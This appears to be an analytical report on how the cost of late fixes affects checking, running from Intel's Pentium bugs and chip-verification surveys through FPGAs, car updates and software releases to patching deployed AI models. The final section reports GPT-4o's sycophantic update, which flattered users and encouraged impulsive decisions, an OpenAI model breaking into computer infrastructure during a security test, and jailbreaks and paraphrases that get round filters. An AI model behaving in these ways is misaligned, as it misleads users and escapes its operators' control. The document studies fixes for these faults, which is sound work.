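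Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, calculated that it could happen every few days. On 12 December IBM stopped shipping the computers, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip, which led to the $475 million charge. *Intel's $475 million error* mostly supports Intel's estimate. Nicely appears to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use, and IBM's analysis seems to have relied on numbers especially likely to trigger it.

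The $475 million was the cost of a recall, not a respin, and it was much harder to predict than the cost of new masks. Some of Intel's earlier 386 processors multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly under certain conditions. Intel labelled those chips for 16-bit software only and sold them anyway. There were some embarrassing headlines, but people soon forgot the matter. A manager at Intel in early 1994 could reasonably have expected a very rare division error to cost even less than the 386 bug. Ken Shoemaker, a Pentium engineer, suggested that the division bug caused an outcry because customers could easily reproduce it on their own computers.

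Intel also found a way to make later fixes cheaper. Microcode is the low-level instructions that control how a processor carries out more complex ones. Nobody could change the Pentium's microcode after manufacture, but the Pentium Pro of 1995 could load up to 60 replacement microinstructions whenever the computer started. Intel had added this feature for debugging and testing, and realised after the division bug that it was also valuable for corrections. A company with a high L (the cost of a late fix) can therefore check more or lower L, and lowering L reduces the benefit of checking.

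### The Pentium 4

Intel was checking on a much larger scale by the time it designed the Pentium 4. Bentley's *Validating the Intel Pentium 4 Microprocessor* described the work in 2001, shortly after the chip's launch. The validation team began with a core of ten people who had worked on the Pentium Pro. Intel hired about 60 more in 1997 and 1998, most of them new graduates, and at one stage recruitment took up a quarter of the core team's effort. The design had 42 million transistors and took more than a million lines of code to describe.

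Engineers filed 7,855 logic bugs before tape-out in December 1999. Simulation found 5,809 of them, reading through the code found 1,554, and formal verification and several smaller methods found the other 492. Intel kept several thousand computers running simulations day and night, but a simulation of the whole chip managed only about three to five clock cycles a second. The simulations added up to 238 billion cycles, which a real processor running at 1 GHz would complete in about four minutes. (Bentley says two, but a billion cycles a second gives four.)

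The Pentium 4 was the first Intel project to use formal verification on a large scale. The team couldn't prove the whole design correct, so it concentrated on floating-point arithmetic and the logic that decodes instructions, because bugs there had reached released chips before. By tape-out it had more than 10,000 proofs, and the work had uncovered over 100 bugs, a small share of the total. Bentley believed that no other check before manufacture would have found about 20 of them. One affected multiplication under a particular rounding setting, and random numbers would have triggered it about once in 5 × 10^20 attempts. Another affected addition. If either had shipped, Bentley wrote, Intel would have faced the prospect of a recall like the one in 1994.

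This is direct evidence that the cost of a late fix influenced how Intel checked its chips, though Bentley was again thinking of the cost of a recall. New masks would have cost Intel the same for a bug in the arithmetic as for one elsewhere in the same layers, so the fear of another recall better explains why Intel applied its most demanding checks to the arithmetic.

More than a year before tape-out, Intel's team also wrote and reviewed an extensive list of criteria for deciding whether the design was ready. The team had learned from experience not to leave this until tape-out was imminent. As a rough gauge of readiness, it tracked the number of cycles simulated, the bugs found and the coverage, meaning the share of listed situations that the tests had exercised.

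At tape-out, the tests had covered almost 90% of about 2.5 million conditions within single units of the chip, and 75% of more than 250,000 conditions that involved several units. Intel went ahead anyway, so its criteria can't have demanded complete coverage. Measuring coverage also showed the team, to its surprise, that one large set of tests had exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the microcode, because the test writers had avoided slow operations. After changing the tests, the team found several more bugs.

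Intel did not expect to sell chips from the first tape-out. It wanted first silicon that could start an operating system and run applications, so that engineers could look for the remaining bugs at full speed. Intel approved the processor for production ten months after tape-out, a company record for a completely new design in this family. A company that already plans to revise the chip saves little on masks by finding one more bug before tape-out, unless that bug would delay the other tests.

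A study of how bugs got into the Pentium 4 design also gives a small example of people being less careful when mistakes are easy to fix. The largest category, at 12.7%, included typing mistakes, careless coding in a hurry and cases where the designer was counting on testing to find the bugs. Intel had good reason to fear another recall, but a mistake that a colleague would catch the next week had little consequence for an individual designer.

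### Proof instead of simulation

A few years later, Intel checked the Core i7's execution cluster mainly by proof, as Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues describe in *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*. This part of the processor carries out the calculations for more than 2,700 basic operations. A single operation on two 80-bit numbers has 2^160 possible inputs, far too many to simulate. The team still used simulation for early trials and some stress tests, but dropped the later stage of running random tests until they had covered enough cases.

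The work took about twenty person-years, with five to eight people on the project at any time. According to Kaivola and colleagues, a conventional team for such a cluster would have been about the same size, or perhaps slightly smaller. Three bugs still reached silicon, the fewest of any cluster on the chip.

One of those three bugs escaped the proofs because the specification was incomplete and treated a condition as if it didn't matter. Another was in logic that the team hadn't finished verifying by tape-out. In the third, the execution cluster correctly followed an agreed procedure for working with the memory cluster, but the procedure itself gave the wrong result. The proofs also missed two bugs that whole-chip simulation then caught. Of the five bugs, three came from incorrect specifications and two from unfinished work.

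The same engineers explain why Intel had previously used proof so sparingly. Thorough simulation finds most bugs, so a team that adds proofs finds only a few more and seems to get little for its money. Projects had therefore used proof only where a missed bug would be visible and costly enough to justify the extra effort. This matches the calculation with L, which predicts that managers will buy the most expensive check where a missed bug would cost the most.

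### How much chipmakers now spend

Siemens has surveyed the industry about verification since 2007, usually every two years, with Wilson Research Group. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Weather Report* presents the 2018 results, in which verification took 53% of project time on average, a share that had hardly changed since 2012. The summary of the latest round, Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), still puts the share at roughly half.

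The number of verification engineers grew more than the share of time spent on verification. From 2007 to 2014, the average peak number of verification engineers on a chip project rose by 12.6% a year, to 2.3 times its starting level, while the number of designers rose by 3.8% a year, or 30% in total. By 2018 a typical project had slightly more verification engineers than designers, and according to Semiconductor Engineering, the designers spent 46% of their time on verification too.

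International Business Strategies (IBS), a consultancy, estimates that a 2 nm chip costs about $725 million to design, including $154 million for verification. That verification budget would pay for almost four complete mask sets at the 3 nm price, so mask costs alone can't explain it. In the earlier calculation, the best budget for checking is never more than about a third of L, however good the checks are. Spending $154 million would therefore make sense only if a late fix cost at least $465 million. A long delay to a very profitable chip, or a recall, could cost that much.

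But that calculation allows for at most one serious bug in a design, whereas a new processor starts with thousands. Much of this spending would be necessary even if masks were free, because nobody could correct 7,855 bugs one respin at a time. Some of what the industry counts as verification is the work of getting a design to function at all. Verification engineers in the 2018 survey spent 44% of their time debugging, more than on any other activity.

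### Fewer chips work first time

Most chip projects have always fallen short of first-silicon success, which suggests that heavy spending does not secure correct chips. Siemens' *Part 12* (2022) puts the long-run share of projects that achieve it at about 30% over the previous two decades. The share was 33% in the 2016 survey, according to Siemens' *Conclusion* (2017), and 32% in 2020, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *ASIC/IC Verification Trends With A Focus On Factors Of Silicon Success*. It then fell steeply, to 5% in the newest results, according to Siemens' blog post *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

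| Survey | First-silicon success | Source of participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 33% | industry lists |
| 2020 | 32% | industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | sample provider |
| 2026 | 5% | sample provider |

The survey changed its method in 2024, which affects the last column. Until 2022 it recruited people from industry lists, including members of Verification Academy, Siemens' own training site. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* explains that since 2024 a sample provider has supplied the participants, who must show relevant experience. The recurring questions kept their wording, but the new group seems to include more people responsible for whole systems. Siemens therefore warns against treating results from before and after the change as equivalent.

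So the fall from 24% to 14.4% may partly reflect a change in who answered. The survey method stayed the same during each of the other falls, from 32% to 24% and from 14.4% to 5%. The 2026 figure comes from 320 people working on chip projects. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of two to three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the latest fall.

These figures have other weaknesses. Some questions in the 2024 survey had many missing answers. Published descriptions of that year's method also conflict. Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) describes a random sample from several purchased industry lists, while another description mentions a sample provider. In 2026, unusually many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. The survey also counts people rather than chips,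 so a large project could appear more than once.

Siemens also sells verification tools, and alarming results help it sell them. Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success* attributes the words in its title to a Siemens vice-president who was presenting new tools at the time. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, the survey's author, Harry Foster, writes that 60–70% of the engineering effort in a chip project should go to verification, which is more than the projects in his own survey reported. He ends the article by recommending a Siemens product. Siemens did exclude its account team's customer list from the 2024 sample to limit bias, and Wilson Research Group carried out the survey, but Siemens wrote the questions and analysed the answers.

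Problems with analog circuits, power, timing or yield caused some of these respins, although Siemens found in 2022 that logic and functional flaws were still the leading cause.

### Have the checks become weaker?

The earlier calculation may explain why heavy spending has produced poor results. L has risen as masks have become more expensive, but k, which measures how much each dollar of checking reduces the chance of a bug escaping, may have fallen faster.

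That could happen without engineers getting any worse at finding bugs. Suppose they miss each fault independently of the others, and every missed fault forces a respin. The chance that a design has no missed faults is then

e^(−m)

where m is the average number of missed faults per design. A success rate of 30% corresponds to an m of 1.2, and a rate of 5% to an m of 3.0. If designs had two and a half times as many faults as before, and engineers were exactly as likely to catch each one, success would fall from 30% to 5%. Bug counts can grow faster than that. Bentley recorded an increase of 350% in the bugs filed before tape-out from the Pentium Pro to the Pentium 4.

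This also explains why companies keep spending on checks when a respin is almost certain. If a design has thousands of bugs, each one found before tape-out is one fewer to track down in silicon, where debugging is harder. Checking can then save a lot of money even if it seldom prevents a respin. With a single possible bug and very weak checks, the best plan would be to stop checking.

Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* proposes that the faults have changed. It argues that checking kept up with larger designs for most of the past 20 years, but that failures now increasingly arise from interactions between the hardware, its software, power management and security features. The finished product can fail even if every block is correct and every planned test passes. The third bug in the Core i7's execution cluster was an early example, because both clusters could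 follow the procedure and still produce the wrong result.

The survey is consistent with a fall in k but can't establish it. Siemens notes that the study doesn't show what caused the decline. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Tape-Out Failures Are The Tip Of The Iceberg*, Brian Bailey blames pressure from the AI boom to deliver much more with the same tools in the same time or less, and in a reply to a reader he mentions cost cutting as another possible cause. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of projects behind schedule rose from 67% to 75%. A team that tapes out early to catch up may have good checks but not finish them.

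Foster has another explanation for the fall in first-silicon success, which he thinks has been steepest among carmakers, cloud computing companies and consumer brands that have begun to design their own chips. In Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, he describes companies used to a culture of "ship fast, patch later" that underestimate how much verification a chip needs. He gives no separate figures for these newcomers, so this is an expert's impression. But if he is right, a respin bill of tens of millions of dollars isn't enough to make a company careful. The company also has to realise how likely a respin is, and some may learn this only from their first failure.

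### Other reasons for rigorous checking

The Pentium 4 shows that respins explain some of Intel's choices less well than recalls and reputation do. Recalls and reputation matter most to companies that sell millions of chips under a famous name. Even for Intel, the damage from the Pentium's division bug was debatable. Robert Colwell, the architect of the Pentium Pro, thought the bug might have helped the company overall, because it made the Pentium famous and showed that Intel would stand behind its products.

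The survey usually attributes the growth of verification teams to chip complexity. Semiconductor Engineering links the growth to chips that combine several processors with many other components. Mask prices were rising in the same years, so we can't tell from the trend over time how much each cause contributed.

Comparing small and large designs may be more informative. Siemens found in 2014 and again in 2016 that smaller designs were less likely to achieve first-silicon success, and very small projects typically don't use advanced verification techniques. If complexity alone determined how much teams check, simple designs would get less checking but should succeed about as often as large ones. Many small chips use older processes with cheaper masks, so their lower success rate suggests that some teams accept more risk when a respin is cheap. However, small chips are often sensors with a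 lot of analog circuitry. In 2022, analog problems contributed to respins on nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million logic gates, and better checking of the digital logic wouldn't have prevented those problems.

Precise specifications make rigorous checking possible. Engineers can prove that a chip multiplies correctly because mathematics and a published standard for floating-point arithmetic define the right answer. The Core i7 team had two volumes of documentation on the processor's instructions, but some internal operations had little documentation, and the team found those the hardest to specify formally. A precise specification also made it harder for Intel to avoid the cost of the Pentium bug, because anyone with a calculator could show that the chip was wrong. In the calculation, a better specification raises k, and it can also raise L if it helps customers prove that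 a product is faulty.

Better tools let chipmakers run checks that had been impractical. Intel had strong reasons to get division right in 1993, but it first made a concerted effort to prove floating-point circuits correct with the Pentium Pro. Kaivola and colleagues call that effort essentially a one-off research project. The Pentium 4 team adopted proof more widely because it judged that the methods had matured, and by the Core i7, engineers could reuse code and strategies from several earlier projects. The high cost of a bug gave Intel a reason to fund this work for more than a decade, but it couldn't make the methods available sooner. New tools also don't always help quickly. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of participants in the 2026 survey use AI for verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% describe it as broadly integrated. First-silicon success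 fell to 5% in the same survey.

Safety standards also press companies to verify their chips, regardless of the price of masks. Companies that make chips for cars or aircraft often have to follow a prescribed development process. In 2016, Siemens compared chip projects that followed such standards with other projects and concluded that a process adopted to ensure safety "does not necessarily ensure quality". The comparison is somewhat unfair because safety features make chips more complex and give engineers more to verify.

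There is some evidence that better checking produces better chips. In the same survey, projects that used more of the advanced verification techniques were more likely to achieve first-silicon success. But the companies running those projects may also have had more experienced engineers. Siemens' *Conclusion* (2022) adds that the survey shows only whether a project used a technique, not how well it was used.

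The Core i7 is more informative because it allows a rough comparison within one chip. The execution cluster's verification team cost about as much as a conventional one, yet fewer bugs escaped from its cluster than from any other. Arithmetic is unusually easy to specify, and the memory cluster had been the largest source of hardware bugs on earlier processors, so the clusters weren't equally difficult. Still, a change of method probably explains much of the result, which can't be due to a larger budget.

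## What happens to checking when a released product is cheap to change?

If the cost of a late fix decides how much developers check, they should check less when a product is cheap to change. The closest comparison with an ordinary chip is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Engineers write an FPGA design in the same languages as for a fixed chip, simulate it with similar tools and load it into the FPGA as a file. To correct a mistake, they load a new file, without buying any masks.

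### FPGAs and fixed chips

According to Siemens' *Part 2* (2016), FPGA teams traditionally took advantage of this by getting the design into the laboratory as soon as possible and sorting out problems there, and they spent less time on verification than teams designing fixed chips. The late-fix argument predicts this, but the strategy isn't necessarily careless, because lab testing is much faster than simulation. An FPGA running at 100 MHz completes as many clock cycles in one second as one of the Pentium 4 team's whole-chip simulations would have completed in about a year. But engineers can see little of what is happening inside the device, and some faults between parts running on separate clocks are hard to reproduce in the lab, according to *2020 Wilson Research Group functional verification study* (Foster, 2020).

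The difference in verification time has since almost disappeared. *UVVM* (2024), an introduction to a code library for testing FPGA designs, cites the 2022 Siemens survey, in which verification took nearly half of FPGA project time. The share for fixed chips is also roughly half.

The next table compares the two kinds of project on other measures. The staff growth figures come from Siemens' *Part 3* and *Part 8*, both about the 2022 survey. Most of the 2024 figures come from *Verification is eating the schedule*, a summary of that year's results by the software vendor Sigasi.

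| | FPGA projects | Fixed-chip projects |
|---|---|---|
| Designers' time spent on verification | 47% (2020) | 49% (2022) |
| Yearly growth in verification engineers | 3.3% (2012–2022) | 6.2% (2007–2022) |
| Projects using the UVM test library (2024) | close to 50% | close to 80% |
| Designs with at least one processor (2024) | 65% | 84% |
| Projects following a safety standard (2024) | 63% | 44% |
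| Projects behind schedule (2024) | about 67% | 75% |

FPGA teams spend almost as much of their time on verification as chip teams do, although they never pay for a respin. Mask prices therefore can't be the main reason verification takes up half of a chip project. Mask prices and chip complexity rose together, so we can't tell from chip history whether complexity alone increases checking. But the average FPGA project had 38% more verification engineers in 2022 than in 2012, and only 18% more designers. FPGA teams don't pay for masks, so growing complexity can increase checking by itself.

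The two groups differ more in how they check. Chip projects are much more likely than FPGA projects to use the Universal Verification Methodology (UVM), a standard library for building test programs. Engineers often use it for constrained-random testing, in which a computer generates large numbers of random but valid inputs. *The State of FPGA Functional Verification* (Payne, 2023) reports that 22% of FPGA projects had no verification engineers, so the designers checked their own work.

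FPGA teams also took up formal verification later, but they are catching up. Their use of formal property checking was growing by 10% a year, according to Foster's 2020 report. Its use on fixed chips grew by about 4% a year between 2012 and 2022, according to Siemens' *Part 9*. *Part 9* also shows that chip teams use property checking much more on designs with over ten million logic gates, so some of the remaining difference may come from design size rather than the cost of a respin.

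### More bugs reach production

FPGA projects don't have respins, so survey respondents instead report how many "non-trivial" bugs escaped into production. In Verification Academy's *FPGA Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), 87% of projects had at least one. In the next table, the 2016 figure comes from Siemens (2016) and the 2022 figure from Siemens' *Part 2* on that year's survey.

| Survey | FPGA projects with no escapes | Chip projects with first-silicon success |
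|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22% | 33% |
| 2020 | 17% | 32% |
| 2022 | 16% | 24% |
| 2024 | 13% | 14.4% |

Siemens reports that in the 2026 survey, which had 284 participants working on FPGAs, escapes rose again and first-silicon success fell to 5%.

In the table, FPGA projects did worse every time, as the late-fix argument predicts, but the gap shrank from 11 percentage points to about one while masks for the newest chips were becoming more expensive. If the cost of a respin were what kept chip teams ahead, the gap should have grown. Larger designs could easily account for the decline on the FPGA side, even if nobody became careless. By the earlier formula for missed faults, a fall from 22% to 13% means that the average number of missed faults per design rose from 1.5 to 2.0.

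The two columns also measure different things. A respin usually corrects a fault that engineers found before the chip went into production, whereas an FPGA escape is a bug that got past both simulation and lab testing. The number of respins therefore doesn't show how many bugs reached customers. The survey used to count FPGA teams' iterations in the lab, which look more like respins, but Foster was never convinced that the two were comparable. The 2024 change in how Siemens recruited participants also affects both columns.

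The two groups also differ in production volume. Companies choose FPGAs mainly for products they make in small numbers, because there is no large one-time cost to spread over the units sold. Such a product brings in less money to pay for verification, and a bug in it affects fewer customers, so companies would have reason to check it less even if a fix cost the same as for a chip.

Some late fixes to FPGAs are expensive too. In military and aerospace equipment, for example, Siemens says that removing the cover to update an FPGA means validating the whole system again. Yet *Raising the Bar in Mission-Critical Verification*, a Verification Academy report on that industry, describes many FPGA teams that still rely mainly on lab testing. It calls the practice a holdover from when designs were simpler and the risks lower. If so, teams can keep a habit that made sense when fixes were cheap even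 after fixes become expensive.

Siemens also found that, in both 2018 and 2020, FPGA projects with no bug escapes were more likely to use the more advanced verification techniques, a statistically significant difference. *Less than one-in-five FPGA projects avoid bug escapes* (Dempsey, 2020) highlights two methods of measuring how much of a design the tests have exercised. But, as with fixed chips, the survey doesn't show how well the teams used these techniques, or whether the techniques prevented escapes.

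Safety standards made less difference to FPGA projects than one might expect. Siemens compared projects that follow the standards with others and reached the same conclusion as for fixed chips, with the same caveat that safety features add complexity. The standards add cost and documentation, and they apply where faults can be dangerous, so projects that follow them should have strong reasons to check.

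### Processors with patchable parts

Makers can also change parts of some otherwise fixed chips after selling them. The Pentium Pro's replaceable microcode was an early example, and later processors use the same idea. The original microcode is in permanent memory, and a small writable memory next to it holds corrections. The processor keeps a short list of addresses where the original is wrong, and when it reaches one of them, it runs the correction instead. The corrections disappear when the power goes off, so the computer must reload them each time it starts.

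Designers also build in switches, called "chicken bits", that turn off a feature or make the chip use a slower, simpler method. Start-up software or a microcode update can set them on machines that customers already own. In August 2014, Intel disclosed a bug in TSX, a new set of instructions for programs that share memory, and disabled the instructions with a microcode update. Customers lost the feature but didn't need a new processor.

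Neither method works for every fault. Simple operations such as addition normally don't use microcode, because it would slow them down. A switch helps only if designers added it before tape-out and the chip can work without the feature it turns off. Neither method can repair a broken wire or improve a poor manufacturing yield, and a fault that stops the computer from starting may also stop it from loading the correction. Space for corrections is also limited.

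If the late-fix argument is right, designers should check parts more thoroughly when they can't patch them. No published study seems to have compared the checking of patchable and unpatchable parts, and Intel's accounts give mixed evidence. The Pentium 4 team concentrated its proofs on arithmetic and instruction decoding, which depend heavily on fixed circuits, but the team said it did so because bugs there had escaped before. It also improved its tests of the microcode, which can be patched, after finding that the tests covered too little.

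Switches may affect what designers attempt more than how much they check. A team can include an ambitious feature knowing that it can turn the feature off later. If a bug forces it to do so, the company loses that feature. This is still a loss if customers bought the processor for it, but a much smaller one than a recall.

### Cars that update themselves

Cars may offer a better test, because the cost of fixing their software has fallen while much else about them has stayed the same. Carmakers used to have to bring a car into a workshop to correct its software, but many can now send the correction over a mobile or wireless connection (an over-the-air update). Perforce, a software vendor, cites an estimate from Harman that this reduces the cost of a software recall from $500 per car to $66.50. Harman sells over-the-air software, so its estimate may be optimistic.

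For a recall of a million cars, that would reduce the bill from $500 million to $66.5 million. In the earlier calculation, with k (how well checks work) at 0.1, the lower bill would cut a carmaker's best spending on checks from $38 million to $18 million and raise the chance of a recall from 2% to 15%. These figures leave out harm from accidents and damage to the company's reputation, whose costs a remote update doesn't reduce.

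A remote update doesn't avoid the publicity of a recall either. The Conversation's *What are automotive over-the-air updates* explains that US law requires a carmaker to notify the safety regulator and all affected drivers of a safety fix, however it delivers the fix. But the carmaker first has to decide whether an update counts as a recall. Raviv, writing for the law firm Sidley, warns companies to analyse this carefully and notes that owners may hear of a recall well after the software has changed.

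The share of US vehicle recalls that involved software fixes rose from 12% (34 of 277) in 2014 to 23% (82 of 356) in 2023, according to Dealership Guy's *Software-related vehicle recalls surge since 2014* (2024). The predicted decline in checking could explain this rise, but so could the increase in the amount of software in cars. Carmakers may also be more willing to recall cars for minor faults that they can fix cheaply.

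The counts also don't measure faults in software. WardsAuto's *Software-Related Recalls and the Auto Industry’s Ongoing Evolution* points out that many of these recalls use software to correct problems it didn't cause, including hardware defects. Definitions also vary widely. ABI Research's *A Smooth Journey to Next-Generation Vehicles Depends on Automotive Over-the-Air (OTA) Updates* puts the share of software-related recalls in 2022 at 12%, while Dealership Guy's figures imply 22%. ABI also found that these recalls covered 32% of all recalled vehicles, so their share of recalls understates their share of affected vehicles.

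Comparing manufacturers is also inconclusive. ABI describes Tesla as the leader in over-the-air updates, so Tesla should have the weakest reason to check its software before selling a car. Yet Dealership Guy counts 26 software recalls for Tesla since 2014, compared with 82 for Chrysler and 66 for Ford. But Tesla sells far fewer models, and for much of that period it sold far fewer cars.

AutoSoftToday's *Software Recall Statistics* (2026), from a small tracking site, counts 232 software recalls in the US in 2025, covering nearly 18 million vehicles. It classes 13.4% of the recalls as rework, meaning that a carmaker had to redo an earlier fix. Carmakers may test a repair less when they can easily send another, but we can't tell without the same figure for mechanical repairs.

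The evidence on cars shows that cheaper repairs have changed how companies carry out recalls, but it doesn't show whether companies check less before a car goes on sale. A proper test would track the number of software faults in newly sold cars before and after each manufacturer introduced remote updates, and compare the change with the trend at manufacturers that hadn't introduced them. No such study seems to exist.

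### The case for releasing often

Many software engineers would object that a long round of checks before a big release is a poor way to prevent failures. They prefer to release small changes often and withdraw any that cause trouble. The best-known evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software developers. *DORA 2025* (2025) refers back to the programme's most striking claim, that the best teams could release software hundreds of times a day and still have fewer failures.

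Suppose, for example, that each change to a program has a 5% chance of introducing a fault. If a company releases twenty changes together, the chance of at least one fault is 64%. Releasing them one by one leaves the expected number of faults at one, but makes a fault much easier to deal with.

Suppose a fault costs $10,000 for every hour that all users have it. If it comes in a release of twenty changes, engineers can withdraw all twenty, including the good ones, or leave the fault in place while they look for the cause. If they leave it and take ten hours to find the cause, the fault costs $100,000. When they release a single change, they know what to withdraw. If they also release that change to 1% of users first, and notice and remove the fault within an hour, it costs $100.

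DORA's best-known measures of how well teams do this are how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how quickly they recover from a failure and what share of releases fail. Its latest survey ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025 (DORA, *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development*, 2025). The *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) uses survey responses from nearly 5,000 people and more than 100 hours of qualitative data.

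Survey responses can show that frequent releases and few failures go together, but not that one causes the other. A company with skilled engineers and good tools might achieve both, while a struggling company that just released more often might do worse. Participants also report on their own work, so a team that doesn't notice its failures will report few.

The link between speed and reliability is weaker than the slogan suggests. If the two always improved together, the share of failed releases should have fitted with DORA's other measures, but RedMonk (2025), an analyst firm, explains that it was consistently an outlier. In 2024 DORA therefore added a second measure of stability, the share of releases that are unplanned and made because of a problem in the live product. In 2025 it also stopped sorting teams into performance tiers, so the old comparison between the best teams and the rest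 has no direct successor.

The 2025 results also show that releasing more isn't enough to make software delivery stable. About 95% of participants used AI in their work, and Google Cloud (2025) reports that greater use of AI still went with less stable delivery. It attributes this to AI speeding up development and exposing weaknesses later in the process. More changes lead to instability unless a team has strong automated tests, good records of each version and fast feedback.

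Teams that release often and do it well therefore still check beforehand. They have automated much of the checking, so a computer can test every small change at little extra cost. Cheap fixes alone don't lead teams to do this. FPGA teams have been able to change their designs cheaply for decades, yet Elvegard (2025) reports that many still do only a quick test before going to the lab. His employer develops a free tool for automating such tests, so he has a reason to stress the problem, but the survey's escape figures suggest it is real.

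Fast releases also limit the damage only if someone notices the fault. If nobody notices the fault in the example for 30 days, by which time every user has it, it costs $7.2 million instead of $100. Crashes and failed payments are usually obvious, but a program that gives plausible wrong answers may not produce any complaints. Releasing it in stages doesn't help if the first users can't tell that anything is wrong.

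The harm from each fault also has to be small. Giving a new version to 1% of users limits how many people a fault affects, but not how badly it affects each of them. That is acceptable if a shopping website fails to load, but the first time a car's brakes fail, someone may die before the company knows about the fault.

Finally, withdrawing the change has to undo the damage. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The fault was obvious, and the company withdrew the update in under an hour and a half. But many computers crashed every time they started, before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand.

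## What does it cost to fix a released AI model, and does the fix hold?

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can fix it there, without the computer-by-computer repairs that CrowdStrike's faulty update required. It can go back to an older version, give the model new instructions, add a filter, train the model further or train a new one from scratch. These fixes differ enormously in cost, and the cheap ones can't correct every fault.

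### Going back to an earlier version

A rollback changes only which set of weights the servers load. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in April 2025 after an update made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

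According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. OpenAI took longer to recognise the fault than to remove it, and the old model was back about five days after the release began.

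OpenAI didn't say how much the rollback cost. The computing can't have cost much, since the older weights already existed. But the company also lost the improvements in the same update, which was supposed to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data.

OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. The model did well on the standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this "the wrong call".

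The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and that preference probably helped cause the fault. It also made the fault look like an improvement in the trial, so releasing a change to a few users first offers little protection against faults that users like.

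Although the repair was quick, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when other results look good. The cost of the rollback alone would hardly justify the extra checks, so the company was presumably more worried about its users and reputation.

A rollback works only if an earlier version lacks the fault. If every version of a model will help with a dangerous request when the user words it cleverly enough, a rollback won't fix the problem.

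### New instructions and filters

New instructions are just as quick to install and cost little to write. How well they work depends on the model and the fault. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) tested short instructions such as "Generate safe responses" on several small models whose weights anyone can download. In Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, the instruction reduced the share of prompts known to provoke offensive text that drew at least one toxic reply only from 99.2% to 83.1%. It also did nothing against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.

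Instructions can do much more for a newer model. After an incident in July 2026, OpenAI measured how often a model would break into computer infrastructure during a difficult security test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. OpenAI didn't say how much of the reduction came from the instructions rather than the software.

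A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks user inputs or the main model's outputs and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. Adding one doesn't change the main model's weights, but the developer pays for extra computing on every request, and the filter blocks some legitimate requests by mistake. If a suitable filter already exists, the developer can switch it on quickly. Otherwise, the developer has to build and test one.

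A released model is hard to fix mainly because users can phrase the same request in endless ways. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that blocking one malicious prompt may not block a paraphrase of it. They cite a proof by Vassilev that no fixed set of filters and similar safeguards can stop every possible attack. Filters are still useful because developers can keep updating them, but no single update can stop every attack.

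### More post-training

Arif and colleagues wanted a fix that companies could send out between major model releases, which they say typically come once or twice a year. Their patch works rather like an instruction written by a person, except that it comes from training. A language model turns each piece of text into a list of numbers before processing it, and the patch is 50 extra lists placed in front of the user's text. Training adjusts these lists, which don't have to correspond to any words, and leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

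The method needs a second, safer model to learn from. In the first stage, training adjusts the patch until the faulty model reproduces the safer model's answers. The second stage uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, a safe one from the safer model and an unsafe one from the faulty model. Training then reduces

−log σ(β × [log(p⁺(s)/p(s)) − log(p⁺(u)/p(u))])

where s is the safe answer and u the unsafe one. The faulty model gives an answer with probability p before the patch and p⁺ after it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls how strongly the comparison counts. The whole expression gets smaller as the patch makes the safe answer more likely relative to the unsafe one. Both stages are necessary. The first alone left toxicity close to its original level, and the second alone made the text much less fluent.

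The next table shows the results for toxic replies and for a set of 320 plainly harmful requests.

| Test and model | Original | With a written instruction | With the patch | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic reply, Llama-2-7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% |
| Prompts with a toxic reply, Llama-3-8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% |
| Prompts with a toxic reply, Aya-23-8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
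| Harmful requests with an unsafe reply, Gemma-2-9B | 68.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an unsafe reply, Mistral-7B | 70.0% | 57.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests with an unsafe reply, Llama-3-8B | 68.0% | 28.1% | 0% | 0% |

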